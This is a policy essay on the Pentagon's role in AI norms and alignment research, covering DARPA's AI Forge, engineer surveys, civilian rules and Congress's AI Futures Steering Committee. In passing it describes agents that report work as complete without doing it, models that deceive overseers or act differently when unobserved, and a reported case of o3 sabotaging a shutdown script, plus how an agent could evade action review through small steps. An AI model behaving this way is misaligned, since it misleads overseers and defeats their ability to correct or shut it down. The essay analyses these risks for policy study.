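AI Forge comes closer to alignment than the earlier programs. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for such a program, and DARPA then developed it with two civilian bodies, the NSF and CAISI, NIST's AI testing center. Eight leading AI companies attended a workshop used to help choose its 15 research challenges.

The agenda distinguishes two ways an AI system can end up with the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, the training objective leaves out what people want, as when an agent earns reward for shortening the backlog rather than for repairing trucks. In goal misgeneralization, the agent learns a goal that worked in training but fails elsewhere. If the nearest depot always had the right parts during training, the agent might learn to choose the nearest depot instead of the one with the parts.

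Another challenge is to build a secure enclosure for an agent whose goals may differ from the operator's. Checking everything the agent does takes too long. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs five minutes to review each one, full review takes 833 hours, or a day's work for about 100 people. DARPA suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions. If those make up 1 percent of actions, one person can review them in a little over eight hours. But the software must then sort the actions correctly, and an agent could still do damage through many small steps that each look harmless.

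AI Forge is not yet evidence that defense leadership helped. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a program page from August 2026, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results.

### Whether others neglected the research

In its agenda, DARPA justifies the program by arguing that these problems have no immediate commercial payoff and so are "underfunded and under-explored". DARPA benefits from that argument, and the record is mixed. In 2013, six years before DARPA announced GARD, Google researchers described the kind of attack the program studied. AI companies now employ their own interpretability and alignment teams, partly because customers do not want agents that mark work as complete without doing it.

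Civilian agencies fund such work as well. In 2023 the NSF and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy offered $20 million for research on safe learning systems. In Britain, ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists research teams working on formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification. ARIA is a civilian agency partly modeled on DARPA, so a government can copy the funding method without giving the money to its military.

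DARPA planned its Explainable AI (XAI) program in 2015, when far fewer companies had safety teams than today. Shared test software is also easy to neglect, because whoever builds it pays for it while competitors get much of the benefit. Shared testing tools could therefore fairly be called neglected before about 2020, though that description is doubtful for alignment research in 2026.

### What AI professionals told CSET

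The argument about willingness assumes that many engineers were reluctant and that the principles changed their minds. The best direct evidence is an old survey from CSET, the Georgetown research center, reported in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020). Between March and May 2020, soon after the Pentagon adopted its principles, the researchers invited about 4,000 AI professionals at US companies to take part, but only 160 (4 percent) responded.

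About 38 percent of respondents felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, 39 percent were neutral and 24 percent were negative. CSET noted in a later article that only 7 percent felt extremely negative. Among those who answered, reluctance was therefore less common than the Google protest suggested. People with strong views may have been more or less likely to reply, although removing references to defense from a trial invitation made no clear difference to the response rate.

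The kind of project mattered more. Each person in the survey read about one of five hypothetical contracts. Of the 21 people who read about a US disaster relief project, 86 percent were willing to work on it, compared with 42 percent of the 19 who read about headsets for American soldiers in combat. With so few people, the true figure for the combat project could be from about 20 to 67 percent, but across the whole survey, people were clearly more willing to do humanitarian work than battlefield work.

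The results on the five ethical principles are less encouraging for the Pentagon. Two-thirds of respondents were not at all familiar with them. After receiving a link to the text, more than half of the 72 people who answered said the principles did not change their willingness, and nearly all the rest said they were more willing. Fewer than 36 people therefore reported a positive effect, and some of them had only just learned that the principles existed, so the principles could not have persuaded them before the survey. But in a separate question, about 40 percent of respondents said a stronger commitment to safety would make them more willing, so a promise they knew about and believed might have worked.

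### Newer evidence on willingness

The research organization RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021, with a response rate of 1.1 percent. CSET later compared this survey with another and found that most respondents in both were open to many kinds of military work. But 71 percent of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, which none of the five principles prohibits.

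*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Among the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated, 48 percent had no concern about military use of their work, and 30 percent were concerned or strongly concerned. Pay ranked first among six listed considerations in choosing a job, and ethics ranked last. The sample is small and differs from CSET's, so the survey cannot show whether attitudes have changed since 2020. The results do suggest that salary and a weak job market could bring engineers to defense work even if defense agencies had no AI principles.

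Companies may have had other reasons to avoid defense work. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. The decision-makers generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, and Bowne concluded that contract law and purchasing procedures were among the biggest obstacles. Faster contracts might therefore have attracted more firms than better principles would have.

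### Principles as public relations

Critics can go further and argue that the principles were meant to improve the Pentagon's image rather than limit its conduct. Aiken and colleagues themselves, like Michael Klare before them, treated the principles as a sign that the department wanted better relations with the technology industry. The gaps GAO found in the department's AI projects also fit this reading, though weak management would explain them equally well.

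A promise made to win over engineers becomes less useful when engineers lose bargaining power. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told Fortune (2026) that layoffs and cost-cutting had left technology workers with less influence. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy, written in that weaker labor market, does not mention the principles, though the change of administration is at least as likely to explain the omission.

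The best reply is that a public promise can constrain an organization even if it made the promise for its image. Because officials had written their commitments down, GAO could measure the department's projects against the tenets, and OpenAI could cite Directive 3000.09 in its contract. Publishing the commitments also made the department easier to criticize.

However, the premise concerns work under stated limits, and the five principles set few. They describe how the Pentagon should build and use AI but forbid no particular use. When Anthropic asked for two prohibitions in 2026, the Pentagon refused. Many engineers then supported the company's limits. *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in February, coalitions that included workers at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI asked their employers to reject unrestricted military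 use. In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported. These workers were not a random sample, but they evidently did not consider the Pentagon's own principles enough.

In a February survey of 1,976 US adults for the think tank ITIF (2026), 67 percent said technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on the use of their products, even when the government disagrees.

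### How much the argument supports

The claim about early norms holds for weapons, where the Pentagon created duties that nobody else had, but in civilian government those norms mostly affected wording. The claim about testing holds for the military's safety habits, which apply to AI agents as well as missiles, but not for its ability to detect a misaligned model. The weakest claim is that principles made people willing to work with the Pentagon. Many were already willing, most of those surveyed did not know the principles, and the Pentagon rejected firmer limits when a supplier insisted on them.

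Research funding is the best evidence that defense involvement produced something civilians could use, but it gives the least support for having the Pentagon set norms first. DARPA started the XAI and GARD programs before the department adopted its ethical principles, and Congress could have given the same money to the NSF. The claims that hold up make it likely that defense involvement improved the oversight of autonomous weapons and added useful tools to AI safety research, but they do not show that civilian AI is much safer because the Pentagon wrote its rules early.

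## Arguments that defense leadership distorted alignment priorities

The argument that the Pentagon's early norms drew attention away from alignment rests on four premises. First, whoever writes the first norms determines which questions later drafters ask. Second, the Pentagon asked whether a use was lawful, whether operators kept control and whether a system was reliable within a defined use, but hardly asked about systems that deceive people or pursue unintended goals. Third, civilian drafters adopted the Pentagon's questions and neglected the rest. Fourth, the Pentagon meant its norms to help it adopt AI, so it set them aside when speed mattered more.

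The Pentagon misdirected civilian policy only if early norms have lasting effects, its own norms left out alignment, and civilian drafters copied the omission. The claim that the Pentagon moved quickly can be true even if one of these conditions is false, because it concerns what happened inside the Pentagon.

### How early norms shape later questions

Political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that power consists partly in keeping issues from coming up for decision. Routine work under a norm can have the same effect. If an office builds its review around legal authority and operator training, it hires lawyers and trainers. An official who later wants to add a question about deception has to find people who can answer it and convince colleagues that the extra work is worthwhile.

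The directive on autonomous weapons shows some of this persistence. Its 2012 phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" reappeared in adapted form in the 2020 principles and word for word in the Senate committee's 2026 bill. In a 2025 law on AI that might rival people at most tasks, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025), Congress asked the Pentagon for guardrails that maintain "appropriate human decision making". Lawmakers seem to have borrowed this language from what officials first wrote for weapons.

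However, other AI norms have changed quickly. GSA rewrote its contract clause twice in about seven months, and the president's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, defined reliability and robustness in NIST's terms instead of the Pentagon's. Early norms seem to last when they come with something expensive to replace. Vendors had designed products to pass the Orange Book's graded tests, but the five ethical principles had no tests, so a civilian drafter could have simply added a sentence asking about deception. The premise is therefore plausible for weapons policy but weak for the Pentagon's general principles.

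### What the Pentagon left out

Directive 3000.09 aimed to prevent attacks on unintended targets. Its 2012 glossary listed causes of failure that included human error, malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The list was not meant to be complete, but it did not mention a system that effectively pursues the wrong goal.

The 2020 governability principle covers unintended behavior, but it helps only after someone has noticed the behavior. None of the five principles requires checking whether a system acts differently when it predicts that it won't be inspected.

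The Pentagon's early focus on reliability and operator control suited its early systems. An image classifier in a munition can mistake a bus for a tank, but it can't deliberately conceal the mistake. Reliability and operator control are still the right things to check for such a weapon. That focus is harder to defend for AI agents that plan campaigns or manage supplies, which the department now wants to use widely.

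The Pentagon also had some warning, because its own advisory board had discussed disobedient AI in 2019. The department did not turn that discussion into a requirement, even when it revised the directive in 2023. DARPA's 2026 research agenda addresses unintended goals and deception, but it offers research funding and sets no rules for the offices that buy and use AI. The premise accurately describes the norms, though the omission became a serious fault only as the department moved toward general-purpose agents.

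### Why civilian rules had other priorities

Civilian drafters borrowed from the defense side, most clearly in the deactivation clause and the abbreviation TEVV. Some of their texts also have the same gap as the Pentagon's. Executive Order 13960, which cites the military principles, has no principle on deception or unintended goals. In July 2024 NIST published a list of risks that GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) describes as "novel to or exacerbated by generative AI". Its 12 headings include false statements, privacy and intellectual property, but none is about models that deceive their overseers.

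The best rival explanation is that civilian rules responded to harms people had already suffered. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported on software Florida courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labeled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face analysis programs misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools.

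Legislators could add rules on such harms to existing laws on discrimination, privacy and consumer protection, which agencies already enforced. A rejected job applicant can complain to a regulator, but until recently nobody could identify a person harmed by a model that had concealed its goals.

Europe provides a test of whether defense leadership or civilian priorities explain the gap in American alignment rules. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act drew on product safety law and fundamental rights. It covered bias, documentation and human oversight, but had no separate duties concerning models that pursue unintended goals. The Commission had little reason to follow the Pentagon, so civilian priorities are enough to explain the same gap in American rules.

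Civilian drafters also reached the subject of alignment before the Pentagon wrote it into its norms:

- President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined a class of powerful models partly by dangerous abilities. One of them was evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".
- The final EU AI Act of 2024 mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in its recitals. The code of practice that followed in 2025 treats loss of control as one of four main risks for developers of the most capable models to assess.
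- California's law on advanced AI, signed in September 2025, lists a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls among the incidents that developers must report, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

A defender of the third premise could reply that these rules apply to developers, while the rules for civilian agencies' own use of AI do not address deception. OMB's April 2025 memo requires testing and monitoring of high-impact AI but no specific check for deception. This is a gap, but the European comparison applies here too. Nothing in the record suggests that OMB would have required such a check if the Pentagon had never published its principles.

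### The separate roots of alignment research

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the alignment problem in *Science* in 1960, warning that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. Wiener had worked on aiming antiaircraft guns during the Second World War, but in 1947 he publicly refused to help with guided missiles. The military also paid for much early AI research, so defense had some influence on the field's origins, but Wiener's concern with purposes did not come from a Pentagon rule.

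Modern alignment research grew mostly in nonprofits, universities and AI companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit funded by private donors, worked on corrigibility, or how to build AI that accepts correction. In 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to what they wanted. A model learned to predict those choices and rewarded the robot accordingly. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write as a formula. Companies later used versions of this method to train chatbots.

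AI companies' safety frameworks came later, starting with Anthropic's in September 2023, OpenAI's that December, and Google DeepMind's in May 2024. These frameworks generally set thresholds in advance. If tests show that a model could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before releasing it. Anthropic modeled its safety levels on the biosafety levels that US health agencies set for laboratories handling dangerous germs. The group now called METR helped develop the general approach.

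None of this work needed the Pentagon's permission, and the five principles do not seem to have slowed it. The frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, which also concern national security officials, and this focus may have drawn some effort away from work on deception. However, the companies and nonprofits also had their own reasons for focusing on those threats.

By 2026, the Pentagon's overseers were using the companies' frameworks as a reference. In a March letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked how Chinese developers' security frameworks compare with those of OpenAI and xAI (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Banks used the companies' documents, rather than the department's principles, as the American standard.

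### "Imperfect alignment"

Pentagon officials promoted the Responsible AI program partly as a way to get people to trust and adopt AI. The argument about speed is that a norm justified this way is vulnerable if a later official decides that it slows adoption. Secretary Hegseth decided this about testing, saying in a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that barriers in areas including test and evaluation "are now treated as operational risks".

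In the January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..." The sentence is in a paragraph headed "Speed Wins". Just before it, he tells the department to measure cycle times and adoption rates, and just after it, he orders the CDAO to report how quickly the main projects deploy AI. He doesn't define alignment, which could mean at least three things here.

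| Meaning of "alignment" | What the department would accept | How well it fits the memo |
|---|---|---|
| A model pursues the goals people intend | An agent that sometimes closes repair requests without repairs | Well, since the memo is about deploying AI models |
| A model stays within its developer's limits | A model that permits uses its developer opposes | Poorly, since the memo treats removing those limits as an aim, not a risk |
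| Offices and policies agree with one another | A tool that goes into use before every office has signed off | Well, since the paragraph is about slow procedures |

The third meaning deserves more attention because the Department of War memo uses related words in two other places, both about agreement between policies. It describes the strategy as "aligned with America's AI Action Plan" and orders the CDAO to make sure that existing guidance "aligns with" the memo. Officials often use "alignment" this way, so Hegseth may have meant that the department should not wait for every office to agree.

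The technical meaning is also natural in a memo about the newest AI models, and readers in the field will probably assume it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, took the sentence as a sign that the department would favor speed over reducing security risks such as tampering with AI systems. The sentence is therefore weak evidence that Hegseth knowingly accepted misaligned models and better evidence that he was careless, because a secretary who took technical misalignment seriously would have had good reason to rule out the technical reading.

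If the sentence does refer to misaligned models, it is too general to be right for every system. Suppose a month of testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, and a month's delay would cost the department $1 million in lost work. Testing is worth the delay if

0.015 × cost of failure > $1 million,

which means a failure that would cost more than about $67 million. An assistant that drafts letters is unlikely to do that much damage, but an agent that clears aircraft for flight could.

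Delay can cost more in wartime. If a month's delay costs $20 million, waiting is justified only if the failure would cost more than about $1.3 billion. Hegseth's view could therefore be right for many tools in wartime, and he told officials to weigh risks as if the country were already at war. He could also argue that newer models sometimes behave better, so a slow office may be stuck with a worse one. But to make the comparison, an official needs to estimate how likely a failure is and how much testing would reduce that likelihood, and the same strategy treats the process that produces such estimates as a blocker.

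The Pentagon lowered the priority of its AI norms without repealing them. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from "cautious governance first" to "speed of adoption first", but the memorandum also requires rigorous testing and systems that people can steer and control. Directive 3000.09 and the five principles remain in place.

### The repeal of January 2025

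Civilian norms have also proved fragile. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after President Biden signed it. The five military principles, by contrast, have been formally in place for more than six years.

The revoked order had required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold meant for systems larger than any then public. Revoking the order also ended their duty to report red-team results, the federal requirement that came closest to a test of whether a model could deceive its overseers. NIST's voluntary framework stayed in place.

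An executive order on civilian AI lasted less time than a defense secretary's memo, and a new leader could change either with a signature. This weakens the idea that the Pentagon's norms were fragile because of their military purpose. A norm's legal form seems to matter more to how long it lasts than who wrote it.

The federal inventories of AI uses support this explanation. Executive Order 13960 first required them in 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in December 2022. The requirement remained in force after the repeal, and OMB told agencies in an April 2025 memo to continue the inventories. They have also become more useful as AI has spread. At the 11 agencies whose inventories GAO examined, reported uses of AI rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282.

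Critics reply that a norm can fail while it is still in force. The Pentagon kept its principles but left much of its plan for applying them unfinished. That is a fair criticism of the Pentagon's follow-through, but given what happened to the 2023 order, it does not show that a civilian agency would have protected similar norms better.

### Uses outside the civilian rules

Civilian rules often stop where military use begins.

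| Civilian rule | What it leaves out | What it may still cover |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes | Systems that also have a civilian use, and general-purpose models on the EU market |
| OMB's April 2025 memo on using AI | AI in national security systems | Routine defense software, such as payroll or logistics tools |
| Federal AI inventories | The Department of Defense | Other agencies' unclassified and nonsensitive uses |

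The EU's exemption applies to systems used exclusively for military purposes. A system that finds people in drone images is outside the act if only armies use it but is covered if a police force adopts it. The act's recitals explain that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that international law is the better framework for lethal force. The EU therefore had constitutional reasons for the exemption that did not depend on the Pentagon's example.

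OMB's memo exempts national security systems. Federal law defines these to include systems used for intelligence, for commanding military forces or as part of a weapon, but generally not routine business software. The supply office's repair agent could therefore fall under the memo if it runs on an ordinary unclassified network, while targeting software is exempt.

The Pentagon's exemption from the inventories mainly limits what outsiders can know. People can look up how the Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI, but the Pentagon does not have to publish a comparable list. Even the reported number of its AI projects became public through a GAO audit.

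These exemptions leave the most dangerous uses of AI outside civilian rules, including choosing targets, carrying out cyberattacks and analyzing intelligence. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the war with Iran had made clear that AI is "at the heart of American warfighting". Military law, intelligence rules and Directive 3000.09 still apply to many of the exempted uses, but officials in the organizations that use the AI do much of the enforcement.

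Ending the exemptions would have a limited effect on alignment. If OMB's memo covered Maven, the Pentagon would have to assess Maven's impact and provide suitable human oversight, but it would not have to test whether the underlying model behaves differently when unobserved. Rules for model developers matter more for this problem, because a model's goals come largely from its training, whoever the customer is. The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply to developers, but they could miss a military version that a company never offers in Europe.

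Congress has similarly limited which AI systems the Pentagon must assess. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. It also excludes systems used only for research and testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. A planning tool for 40 senior commanders, for example, would fall below the threshold.

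### The AI Futures Steering Committee

The same act contains the best evidence that the Pentagon is not ignoring advanced AI. In Section 1535, Congress ordered the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee's subject is AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). The section does not define AGI, but the term usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

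The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the military services, several under secretaries and the head of the CDAO. The department renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office in November without changing its mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

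Congress gave the committee six tasks:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing such AI and reducing its risks;
- forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI;
- assess how adversaries may develop and use AI;
- analyze how advanced AI would affect military operations and commanders;
- develop a strategy for overseeing it, with guardrails against misuse and an assessment of people's ability to override it;
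- prepare defenses against adversaries' use of it.

The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by January 31, 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate ends on December 31, 2027.

The committee has produced nothing public so far. As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of whether the department had set it up on time or whether it had met, though the law did not require the department to announce either. They also noted that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Busy leaders could hand the work to subordinates who have less power to settle disputes. But the committee will have 11 months after the report to put its findings into effect, if Congress keeps asking about them.

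The mandate is better counterevidence than the results. A military department that must plan for AI more advanced than today's systems, and for people's ability to override it, has to consider some of the questions alignment researchers ask. But the initiative came from Congress, where Senator Mike Rounds had introduced a bill for a similar committee in July 2025 (Rounds, 2025). The committee therefore shows that elected civilians can widen the Pentagon's agenda, but it is weaker evidence of what the department would have done by itself.

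The law also does not mention deception or unintended goals. The committee could cover both under "risk mitigation", but it could also complete its report by discussing only misuse, staffing and China. Senator Banks encouraged the emphasis on China in his letter, which suggested six topics, including China's progress, secret data centers and sabotage of American AI. He asked whether AI could rapidly improve itself and give one country a lasting lead, but not whether an American system might escape its users' control.

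Lawmakers could have used more direct language. In June 2026 Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed amending the next defense bill to address AI that resists shutdown, evades oversight or deceives the people responsible for it. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Foushee, 2026) would have the department review these risks, set a standard of evidence for judging whether a system threatens human control, and stop using any system that fails it.

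Such a rule is hard to write. Another part of the amendment would ban any advanced system that could foreseeably resist shutdown or deceive its overseers without authorization, even if the attempt failed. A system counts as advanced if its training took more than 10²³ calculations, a threshold OpenAI's GPT-3 passed in 2020. Since OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in a few test runs, a literal reading could bar the Pentagon from most of the models it now buys. The review with a standard of evidence is more practical because it would let officials distinguish a rare failure in an artificial test from a pattern in real use.

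The White House has since started its own inquiry. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, first met officially on October 15 and asked the president's science advisers to report on three areas of risk (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). One area, "model control and accountability", is closer to alignment than most of what the Pentagon's norms cover. The task force has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, but no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). One of its four leaders is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. That post also gives him a seat on the steering committee and responsibility for the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive the department's testing rules.
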